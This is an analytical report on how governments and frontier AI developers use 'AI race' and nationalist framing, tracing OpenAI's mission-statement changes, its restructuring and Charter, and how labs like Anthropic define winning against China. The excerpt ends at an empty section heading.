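# Race and nationalist framing in AI developers' public messaging, and its effects on competition and safety commitments

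## What race framing is and what is disputed about it

Race framing means describing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest that one country or company will win and the others will lose. It is common in American politics and in the AI industry. Just after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In July 2025 the White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and wrote in the opening sentence that the United States is in a race for "global dominance".

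This report is mainly about frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Much of the race talk is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, which makes it hard to say who is ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AGI to match the most competent humans, and notes that a few researchers think AGI has already arrived.

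Frontier developers also make safety commitments, which are public promises to test, restrict, delay or stop a model under stated conditions. Some include a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax the promise or makes it depend on what rivals do. Safety commitments can be weak even without such a clause. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 sets of ethical guidelines for AI and found little to enforce them beyond damage to a reputation or exclusion from a professional body. Those guidelines were broad principles rather than promises about particular models, but companies can usually change safety commitments they wrote themselves.

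Race framing means describing AI development as a race. It differs from racing dynamics, in which developers or states go faster, or spend less on safety, because they expect rivals to do so. The dispute is about how far the framing causes this behaviour.

### Three races under one name

The phrase "AI race" covers at least three different things, and an argument about one often borrows its evidence from another.

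Companies compete for customers, researchers and capital, and a company's closest rival is often in the same country. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI then used it to take the lead. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats this corporate race separately from the military one, though participants in both feel they must build and deploy quickly to survive.

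Military competition in AI is narrower than headlines suggest. Scholars have fairly strict tests for an arms race, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applies one that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. It requires military spending in two or more rival states to grow by more than 10 percent a year, when 4 to 5 percent is normal. American defence spending on AI research and development was about $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Transformer puts the Pentagon's AI budget request at roughly $800 million in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024, an increase of about 31 percent a year. These figures plainly count something different from the $5 billion, because AI is hard to separate from the software around it. Despite this growth, AI is too small a share of total military spending, which Wallace's test measures, to change the total much.

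The 2021 article instead describes the military situation as a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind. For example, Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and both armies suffered without either gaining much advantage. The political scientist Charles Glaser, whom the article cites, holds that arming in a security dilemma is sometimes rational even when the rival will arm in reply.

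Another supposed race is between states to reach AGI first. It rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a lead big enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in the online essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*). If such an advantage is possible, coming second is worth very little. The Future of Life Institute (2019) published slides that include the question of whether an AGI race would have room for many winners, along with the remark "Beliefs matter". A government that believes in a decisive advantage has a reason to race for it, whether or not the belief is true.

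Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that there is a race. They argue that AI has no finish line, unlike the race to the Moon, and that knowledge leaks, so others can learn from a leader's advance where to look. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades. They also concede that an AI able to improve itself might extend a lead, but they expect diminishing returns to limit this effect. That forecast is the least secure part of their case because it concerns research that AI itself would be doing.

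Governments also have not settled what winning would mean. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) distinguishes between military superiority, economic dominance, and a sphere of influence built by trading access to AI for allegiance. The choice matters because a government preparing for a war fought with AI restricts access to its best models and chips, while one that wants market share sells them.

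### Talk of a race and the race itself

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of the AI race narrative separately from those of an actual competitive race to develop AI. These dangers included corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict. They also asked what researchers could do about these risks, and whether people could describe the rush towards powerful AI in ways that encouraged collaboration.

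The distinction is useful because race rhetoric and an actual race can each occur without the other. A government could talk itself into rushing when no rival is close behind, and companies could race hard without ever mentioning it. Better language would help in the first case but do almost nothing in the second. The paper is a five-page discussion of potential risks and does not estimate the size of either effect.

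### Four positions

Supporters of the democratic-lead argument see race language as an accurate warning about a real rivalry. They hold that democracies must stay ahead because an authoritarian government with the strongest AI could dominate other countries and make its rule at home permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added in 2024 that a healthy lead is good for safety because the leader can use part of it for extra safety work.

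Others think that talk of a race helps create it. Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires, because each country takes the other's announcements and spending as signs of hostile intent and responds. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) tentatively conclude that racing serves a state's interests only if its opponent also races, so a state should avoid provoking its opponent.

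A third group regards race talk as a lobbying tool. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes merging economic and security goals under the banner of an arms race as "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it brings them government patronage. This group alleges threat inflation, which means presenting a rival as more capable or more hostile than the evidence supports. The accusation can hold even if some advocates are sincere, and Transformer accepts that some are.

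Finally, some argue that commercial incentives would drive racing even if nobody had ever mentioned China, because a company that ships late loses customers, staff and investors to one that ships early.

People can hold several of these views at once. Arbel and Tokson, who are among the strongest critics of race framing, accept that normal competitive pressures would continue without it. The camps disagree about how much slower or more careful AI development would be if executives and politicians stopped calling it a race. There is also some disagreement about whether slower development would be better. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes an essay by Sarah Kreps on how faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable, and another by Miles Brundage titled "Unbridled AI competition invites disaster".

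### From words to safety effort

Critics usually describe a route from race language to weaker safety that has three steps, each of which can fail. The language has to change what somebody believes, the belief has to change a policy or an investment, and the new policy or investment has to reduce the effort put into safety.

Listeners may not believe claims about a race. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to New Yorker reporting cited by Transformer. Race language also reaches people it was not meant for. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant remarked that its first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.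 The remark describes the mechanism that the self-fulfilling view depends on, but it is only one person's account.

People who believe in an AI race can still disagree about how to respond to it. The Biden administration believed in one and tightened export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or AI technology abroad. David Sacks, the Trump White House's AI adviser, also believed in one but argued that it was better to have Chinese AI running on American chips. So evidence that officials repeat race language is not enough to show that the language changed what they did.

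The last step, from haste to weaker safety, can happen without a foreign rival, as a case from outside AI shows. According to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard because of "schedule pressures". That hazard caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. Aschenbrenner's argument implies that haste could instead improve safety over time, because a country that hurries early can be careful later.

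Race framing can also have an effect without changing anyone's mind. A company that already wants to drop a precaution can cite China as its reason, which Arbel and Tokson call "a convenient alibi", and this makes the decision easier to defend.

### Which came first

The hardest problem in testing these claims is establishing what caused what. If race talk and AI spending rise together, the talk may have pushed up the spending, but real competition may equally have produced both. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves wrote that the rhetoric "also reflects real shifts in strategy", as research groups competed for a small pool of talent and China announced its ambition to lead the world in AI. China's State Council published its plan to do so in 2017, and American fears of losing an AI race to China date from the same year.

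A justification given after a decision can be mistaken for its cause. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, and DeepSeek released R1 the same day. David Sacks later said that R1 showed the revocation was right, but R1 can hardly have prompted a decision made the day it was released. A more general belief in a race with China may have prompted it, though that is harder to establish.

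The most informative cases are those where the rhetoric does not match the facts. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's later conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This is compatible with his 2018 paper, since a country can plan to lead the world in AI without planning to reach superintelligence first. If his later conclusion is right, American talk of a race to superintelligence cannot simply reflect a real one, though it could still reflect commercial or military rivalry mislabelled as such a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh, and one of his co-authors wrote the Transformer article, so these are not independent findings.

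No one kind of evidence covers all the steps:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company and government documents | What people said, and when the wording changed | Whether anyone believed it, including the people who wrote it |
| Policy studies | Who used the race argument, and for which law or contract | Whether the decision would have been the same without it |
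| Formal models | When a belief about rivals would lead a rational developer to cut safety | Whether real developers meet the model's assumptions |
| Experiments and surveys | What people believe, and whether a change of wording shifts it | Whether ministers and chief executives react as the participants do |
| Historical cases | What people did when they believed in a race, and whether there was one | How much carries over to a different technology |
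| Companies' own conduct | Whether testing, release dates and promises changed | Why they changed |

Experiments handle reverse causation best, because the researcher decides who sees which wording, but they mostly test only the first step. Historical cases can provide evidence about later steps when the race turned out to be imaginary. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) describes two earlier generations of leading experts who "mistakenly thought they were in a race", hurried, and came to regret it. A rival's actual progress cannot explain that hurry, so belief must explain more of it.

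## Mission statements from the founding of the labs to 2026

If race language had displaced the promise to benefit humanity, the change should appear in developers' statements of purpose. These are short, official and mostly dated, so readers can compare successive versions. OpenAI has the longest record because a US nonprofit must describe its mission in a tax return every year.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced its press release. The company's goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and to do so without having to earn a financial return. The founders reasoned that this freedom would let them concentrate on doing good. They also wanted AI to be spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", words that MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to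 Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the next day. Safety was therefore a limit on how widely to share AI, but not part of the stated goal.

### When "safely" and the line about financial return disappeared

US nonprofits state their mission on their annual tax return, Form 990. The statement has some legal weight, because the US tax authority can use it to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) extracted OpenAI's statement from each return covering 2016 to 2024.

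In its 2016 tax filing, OpenAI repeated the goal from the announcement, including the line about financial return, and added that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and share its plans openly. It cut the sentence about openness in the 2018 filing and shortened "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" in the 2020 one. In the 2021 filing, it stopped offering to help the world build safe AI and said that it would develop and deploy safe AI itself. OpenAI added the word "safely" to the mission only in the 2022 filing, which described AI "that safely benefits humanity".

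OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, which chief executive Sam Altman signed on 13 November 2024, was the last to include either "safely" or the line about financial return in the mission box. OpenAI dropped both from its return for 2024, along with a promise to spread the benefits of AI as widely and evenly as possible. The box now contains a single sentence, that the mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Altman signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after OpenAI had restructured its business.

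Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed the deletion of "safely" and pointed out in *Does AI serve society or shareholders* that it coincided with OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business increasingly focused on profit. Only the 2022 and 2023 returns used the word in the mission, although Fortune (2026) incorrectly reported that every earlier filing had included it. Returns before 2022 promised "safe AI technology", however, so Fortune was right that OpenAI had removed all safety language from the statement. The 2024 return still contains the phrase "safely benefits humanity" further down, in a passage about the board's safety committee.

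OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, already gave the mission without "safely" and without the line about financial return. OpenAI had therefore used two versions of its mission for years, and its 2024 tax return brought the wording in its tax filings into line with the Charter. This makes it less likely that anyone wrote a new mission to suit investors, although OpenAI still chose which version to keep.

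The edit also did not change the nonprofit's legal purpose, which is stated in its articles of incorporation. The articles commit OpenAI to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and rule out "the private gain of any person". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) quoted them in opposing the restructuring.

### OpenAI's change of corporate form

In 2019 OpenAI added a "capped-profit" arm, which could take investors' money but limited what they could earn. OpenAI presented the cap as a safety measure in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, arguing that without it the company might have an incentive to pursue profit "without bound" and to deploy something catastrophically dangerous.

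For several years after OpenAI took on investors, its tax returns still described it as unconstrained by a need for financial return. On 27 December 2024, six weeks after Altman signed the last return with that line, OpenAI (2024) published its case for a new structure. The board wanted the structure that was best for "the long-term success of the mission", and expected a successful business to leave the nonprofit better funded. OpenAI had once said that commerce might distort its purpose, but it now presented commercial success as the way to achieve it.

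OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove its directors. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns.

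The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the corporation's mission to be identical to the nonprofit's. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only that mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The dates and reasons are not public, so it is hard to know whether the committee overrode a strong commercial interest. The same critics found no sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, only two of the nonprofit's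 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. The second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026.

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, doubts that corporate form makes much difference. Google is an ordinary for-profit company, OpenAI has had three structures, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust attached. All three state nearly the same mission, and Lévesque argues that they all settle conflicts between mission and financial interest in favour of the latter, because training and running AI is so expensive that they must keep raising money. Anthropic lost $1.26 billion from operations in the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion. Those figures are evidence of financial pressure, but not of how a company decides when money and mission conflict. Kolter's testimony suggests that financial interest does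 not always prevail quickly.

### The promise to stop competing and start assisting

In its Charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The company feared that the final stage of AGI development would become a race that left too little time for "adequate safety precautions".

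The promise applies only if the other project has the right values, takes safety seriously, is close to AGI and is ahead of OpenAI. Only closeness is quantified, and a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, so the other project would have to consent.

The Charter names no outside party to judge whether a competitor is careful enough, how close it is to AGI or who is ahead, so in practice OpenAI would decide. People could also disagree about whether AGI had been reached, since the Charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work".

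OpenAI could easily conclude that the conditions had not been met. Not For Private Gain cites a recent interview in which Altman said he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If that is realistic, several rivals could plausibly be within two years of AGI too. But a company that expects to build AGI first can always reply that no rival will build it sooner.

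*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new set of principles published in April 2026, omits the promise in OpenAI's Charter to step aside but does not withdraw the Charter. Not For Private Gain found the Charter still on OpenAI's website in September, with the promise intact. Euronews (2026) inferred from the omission that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but there is little evidence for this. The 2025 restructuring also relies on the Charter. Delaware's conditions have the new corporation use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission, and California's require the corporation to publish the Charter.

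The legal protection is weak, however. Under the California agreement, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, and the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting. Neither requirement mentions changes to the Charter. Delaware asks for notice of significant changes in corporate governance, which may or may not include changes to the Charter. Directors must also ignore stockholders' interests on safety questions. That rule would matter a great deal if stopping for a rival counted as a safety question, but OpenAI has not publicly explained how broadly it reads the term.

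The Charter's promise to help another developer finish building AGI is still formally in force, but OpenAI has given little indication of how it would carry it out. Altman's new principles are milder. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Under that approach, OpenAI would later resume its own work.

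Altman's reported remarks to employees in October 2026 also fit poorly with the promise. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that he had told staff about three proposals for developing AI safely. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, lists them as an international inspection body, a merger of the main AI labs, and one company so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. Altman preferred the inspection body and rejected the single dominant company. He also said OpenAI could not let itself fall behind while it waited for others to coordinate. The account comes from two people who knew what he had said. The rival it names is Anthropic, another American company.

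### Other developers' missions

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, described its aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, without saying who would benefit. When Google bought the company in 2014, press reports said that the founders had asked for an ethics board and that Google had agreed not to put their technology to military use, but the public could not read the terms of the sale. Google DeepMind now states its mission as building AI "responsibly to benefit humanity", which is more universal wording than DeepMind used before the sale.

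Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company's first certificate, from 2021, referred instead to humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement. Both versions include the word "responsibly".

Meta's mission statements focus on the people who use its products. Its 2017 mission was to give people the power to build community, and in 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. Elon Musk's xAI announced a scientific goal in 2023, to understand the true nature of the universe, with no stated beneficiary.

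The Chinese developer DeepSeek's public slogan is about unravelling the mystery of AGI with curiosity and a long-term outlook. A purely national account of the race would not predict this, since it would lead us to expect a national mission. However, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did use national language in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, where he said that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever.

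| Developer and text | Date | Stated beneficiary | Main words added or dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, announcement | 2015 | Humanity as a whole | First version; no need for financial return; AI shared as widely as is safe |
| OpenAI, tax return | 2016 | Humanity as a whole | Adds helping the world build safe AI and sharing plans openly |
| OpenAI, Charter | 2018 | All of humanity | Adds AGI and the promise to stop and assist; mission sentence lacks "safely" and the line on financial return |
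| OpenAI, tax return | 2018 | Humanity as a whole | Drops openness |
| OpenAI, tax returns | 2020 and 2021 | Humanity | Drop "as a whole"; OpenAI will now build safe AI itself |
| OpenAI, tax returns | 2022 and 2023 | Humanity | Add "safely" |
| OpenAI, tax return | 2024 (signed November 2025) | All of humanity | Drops "safely", safe AI technology, wide and even benefits, and the line on financial return |
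| OpenAI, *Our principles* | April 2026 | All of humanity | Same mission; omits the promise to stop and assist |
| DeepMind, early slogan | 2010s | None named | Solve intelligence, then everything else |
| Google DeepMind, mission | Current in 2025 | Humanity | Adds "responsibly" and the benefit to humanity |
| Anthropic, certificates | 2021, later revised | Humanity | "Long-term benefit" replaces cultural, social and technological improvement |
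| Meta, company aims | 2017 and 2025 | Users, then "everyone" | Adds personal superintelligence |
| xAI, founding goal | 2023 | None named | Understand the universe |
| DeepSeek, slogan | Since 2023 | None named | Unravel the mystery of AGI |

### Did national language replace universal language?

None of these texts names a country or shareholders as the beneficiary, so the companies compared here did not rewrite their missions around a nation. OpenAI changed "humanity" to "all of humanity" in its tax returns, and it opened its June 2026 policy agenda with the same mission (OpenAI (2026)).

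A mission statement that promises to benefit humanity is weaker evidence of good intentions than it may seem. A nonprofit cannot state that its purpose is to benefit investors, and a public benefit corporation has to state a public benefit. Since October 2025, OpenAI's company has also needed the approval of the OpenAI nonprofit to change its mission. A phrase as broad as "all of humanity" rules out very little, so a company can keep it while changing almost everything else.

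Developers added national language in documents other than their mission statements, mainly essays, speeches and policy submissions. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, discusses AI through "commercial, national, and human" lenses and describes countries as having a growing stake in building the most capable systems. But its central claim is still that AI should empower people in general. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* likewise promises AI "in service of humanity" and opposes concentrating power in a few companies, governments or individuals.

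Commercial change came before most of the public talk about national rivalry. OpenAI dropped openness from the mission statement in its 2018 tax return and created a for-profit arm in 2019, while its most prominent public arguments about China and democracy date from 2024 onwards. The words it removed from its mission also concern openness, money and safety, which have more to do with running a business than with competing against a country. This supports the view that commercial incentives would have driven labs to race even without nationalist framing.

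The order of events does not show that commercial pressure alone explains the changes, though. Altman was already telling intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project in 2017, before OpenAI changed its corporate form, so private race talk may be as old as the commercial turn. In its Charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less for safety and security reasons, which could also explain why it dropped openness. It then added "safely" to its mission in its tax return for 2022, the year it launched ChatGPT, and commercial pressure alone does not easily explain why it would strengthen the wording at that time.

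### National leadership as a means to universal benefit

Supporters of an American lead can reply that pursuing national leadership does not replace a lab's mission, because the mission states an end and national leadership may be a means to it. If the argument for a democratic lead is right, keeping democracies ahead could benefit people everywhere, including those under authoritarian governments.

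Since 2018, OpenAI's Charter has held that the company must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. Supporters of a democratic lead in AI apply the same argument to a group of countries. Using national language alongside a universal mission is therefore not hypocritical in itself.

But the Charter also said that OpenAI would abandon its own attempt to build AGI if a careful, "value-aligned" project was about to succeed. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, whom Not For Private Gain's letter cites, said that the goal was not for OpenAI to be the one that builds AGI. The democratic-lead argument usually doesn't say when a developer should stop competing. Its supporters could answer that "value-aligned" already excludes any project an authoritarian state controls, however careful its engineers are. That reading is reasonable, but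 the Charter does not mention nationality, so a Chinese project that met its conditions would qualify as written.

The reply also depends on how the leading country uses its lead. Altman warned in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people behave wildly, and wrote that the solution was for no one to have the ring. A national lead fits that aim if the leading country shares the technology and accepts limits on its power, but not if it uses the lead to dominate others. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, whom her office identifies as "all of humanity". OpenAI's legal purpose therefore requires it to consider the interests of people in China when it argues for American leadership.

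## How AI companies describe national competition

In their essays and policy submissions, AI companies usually describe national competition as a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI, but they disagree about what winning would mean. This disagreement affects the policies they ask for.

### OpenAI and "democratic AI"

In a Washington Post op-ed on 25 July 2024 about who would control AI, Sam Altman described two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI, and in the other, authoritarian governments use it to entrench and expand their power. "There is no third option", he wrote. He asked for better security at AI companies, far more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*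 (Ma, 2024) quotes the op-ed at length. In an interview for Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), Altman complained that Washington was not taking the matter seriously enough.

A year before his op-ed, Altman had supported something like a third option. In May 2023, he and two OpenAI colleagues published a proposal on governing superintelligence, which Rendall and colleagues list among the plans for an international agency. The op-ed kept a role for international bodies, but as one of four steps meant to help a US-led coalition prevail over authoritarian governments.

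OpenAI used more openly national language after Trump took office. On 13 March 2025 it sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan, which began with a quotation from Trump about America's "global dominance" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI wrote that America was approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It judged DeepSeek's R1 no better than several American models, but took it as a sign that the American lead was narrowing.

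OpenAI used the race with China to argue for two policies. It said that if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies lost the right to train on copyrighted work, "the race for AI is effectively over". It also objected to the 781 AI bills then before state legislatures, because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It wanted companies that joined a voluntary federal programme to get relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI would have had commercial reasons to want both policies even without a Chinese rival, so the submission is weak evidence of what the company believes about China, even if its argument is right.

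On 7 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced "OpenAI for Countries", a programme for governments that wanted to build on "democratic AI rails". OpenAI used "democratic AI" to mean AI shaped by a free market, freedom for users and developers, and limits on governments using AI to control their citizens or threaten other states. This definition does not require a country to hold elections. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reported that participating countries would help pay for data centres and get local versions of ChatGPT, and that OpenAI needed to expand abroad for its huge investments to pay off. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Stargate plans to sell ‘democratic AI’ to the world* (2025) described the plan as having a lot of rhetoric and few details.

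The programme's first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described the programme as "rooted in democratic values". OpenAI could defend this by saying that China would otherwise supply the infrastructure, as it had warned in its March submission, but then "democratic" would describe the seller's country more than the buyer's. One of the programme's three principles was to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America, so partners would share in the technology but not as equals.

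OpenAI adapted the argument to its audience. Its *Ideas to Power Democratic AI*, written for Europeans in June 2025, presented the contest as a joint project of the United States and Europe, which had already built the world's "financial rails" together.

### Anthropic and a coalition of democracies

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente strategy" for a coalition of democracies. The coalition would secure the AI supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Its rivals would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the same offer. Amodei called this his current guess at the best approach. He hoped it might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently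 kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

On 26 January 2026, Amodei published a longer and darker essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He ranked the actors most likely to seize power using AI, putting the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with strong AI second, ahead of AI companies. He wanted to arm democracies with AI within limits, and called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda illegitimate for any government.

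Anthropic made a similar case as a company in *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, which describes two scenarios. In one, the United States closes the loopholes in its export controls and has a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028. In the other, it leaves them open, and Chinese developers are only a few months behind or even overtake it. Anthropic estimated that American models were already at least several months ahead. It said Chinese developers had stayed that close by smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad and using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Export controls and action against distillation would also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so it would have reason to ask for them whether or not it believed its own argument.

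Anthropic also questioned the word "race", which it said could give the false impression of a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. It preferred to describe an ongoing contest on four fronts: model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. Anthropic agrees with Arbel and Tokson on this point.

However, in the same paper Anthropic still described "a race for compute", meaning computing power, and said that democracies might have a once-in-a-generation opportunity to secure their lead. It expects an advantage in chips to produce better algorithms and AI that helps build its own successors, which would make the lead durable. If a lead in 2028 would be that hard to reverse, 2028 is in practice a finish line, but there is less reason to hurry if rivals could still catch up afterwards.

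### Three ideas of winning

Some writers, including Aschenbrenner in 2024, think winning means reaching AGI first. Anthropic comes close to this view when it calls model capability the most important of its four fronts. The reasoning is that AI will speed up AI research, so whoever is ahead when this begins may pull further ahead.

Other companies describe winning as getting the rest of the world to use American technology. OpenAI asked the government to ensure that America was "winning diffusion", and used business-plan terms to describe the world outside China and its few allies as a market. Companies that sell chips and cloud services make similar arguments. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the contest would depend mainly on whose technology other countries adopted. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia,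 called for America to win by attracting developers worldwide.

Military superiority is a third goal. Amodei's entente depends on it, and Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, promotes it in much of its public messaging. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argued in a New York Times op-ed in July 2023 that America should build AI weapons because its adversaries would not pause to debate them.

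Some statements don't specify the goal of the competition. In his essay "The future is for everyone", published on 10 August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg wrote of the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues quote this phrase as part of the American race narrative. It concerns the relative speed of the two countries and would fit any of the three goals.

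| Idea of winning | What would count as winning | Who has used it | What it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching AGI first | Having the most capable models when AI begins to speed up its own development | Aschenbrenner (2024), Anthropic (2026) | Keeping chips and model secrets from China |
| Spreading national technology | Most countries build on American chips and models | OpenAI (2025), Microsoft (2025), Nvidia (2025); one of Anthropic's four fronts | Exports and data centres abroad |
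| Military superiority | Democracies can deter or defeat any autocracy | Palantir (2023), Amodei (2024 and 2026) | Military use of AI; for Amodei, also chip controls |

These goals conflict most sharply over selling chips to China, which spreads American technology but helps a rival build stronger models. In January 2026, Amodei likened such sales to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons and then bragging that Boeing had made the casings. A few months later, in another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he rejected the habit of treating AI as an instrument of trade policy. OpenAI avoided the conflict in its 2025 submission by dividing the world into three tiers. It wanted to sell as much as possible to the first tier, sell more cautiously to the second, and keep strict controls on the third, which consisted of China and its allies. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore both supported denying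 China advanced chips, though OpenAI talked more about markets.

### The case for a democratic lead

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, was an early full statement of the democratic-lead argument. One of its chapters is titled "The free world must prevail". Amodei's January 2026 essay is the most developed version by the head of a frontier developer, and it answers several objections. The argument has four premises:

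1. Powerful AI is near.
2. It will give decisive power to whoever has it.
3. An authoritarian state would abuse that power.
4. A lead would give democracies time to make AI safe.

The premise about safety matters because someone could fear a Chinese lead and still oppose racing, if hurrying made AI itself more dangerous.

### Is powerful AI near?

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if progress continued at its exponential rate, though he said this was not certain (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In May Anthropic said it expected "transformative" AI systems to arrive by 2028.

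Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticised these forecasts about two weeks later in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He pointed out that in January 2025 Amodei had expected such systems in 2026 or 2027. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says people have been telling him ever since that AGI is two years away.

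The change in Anthropic's forecast may be smaller than Ding suggests, because a system that arrives in 2027 will also "have arrived" by 2028. Early forecasts that get the date wrong can also still be right about the direction of progress. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, working with the model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. In a 2023 survey, the combined estimate of 2,778 experts was an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, say that predicted timelines have become much shorter since.

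This premise is fairly strong, but the exact date matters more for policy than Anthropic acknowledges. Ding argues that export controls look worse if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, because China would have time to build an advanced chip industry that future controls couldn't affect. Someone who is sure that powerful AI is coming could still reject the controls for that reason.

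### Would it give decisive power?

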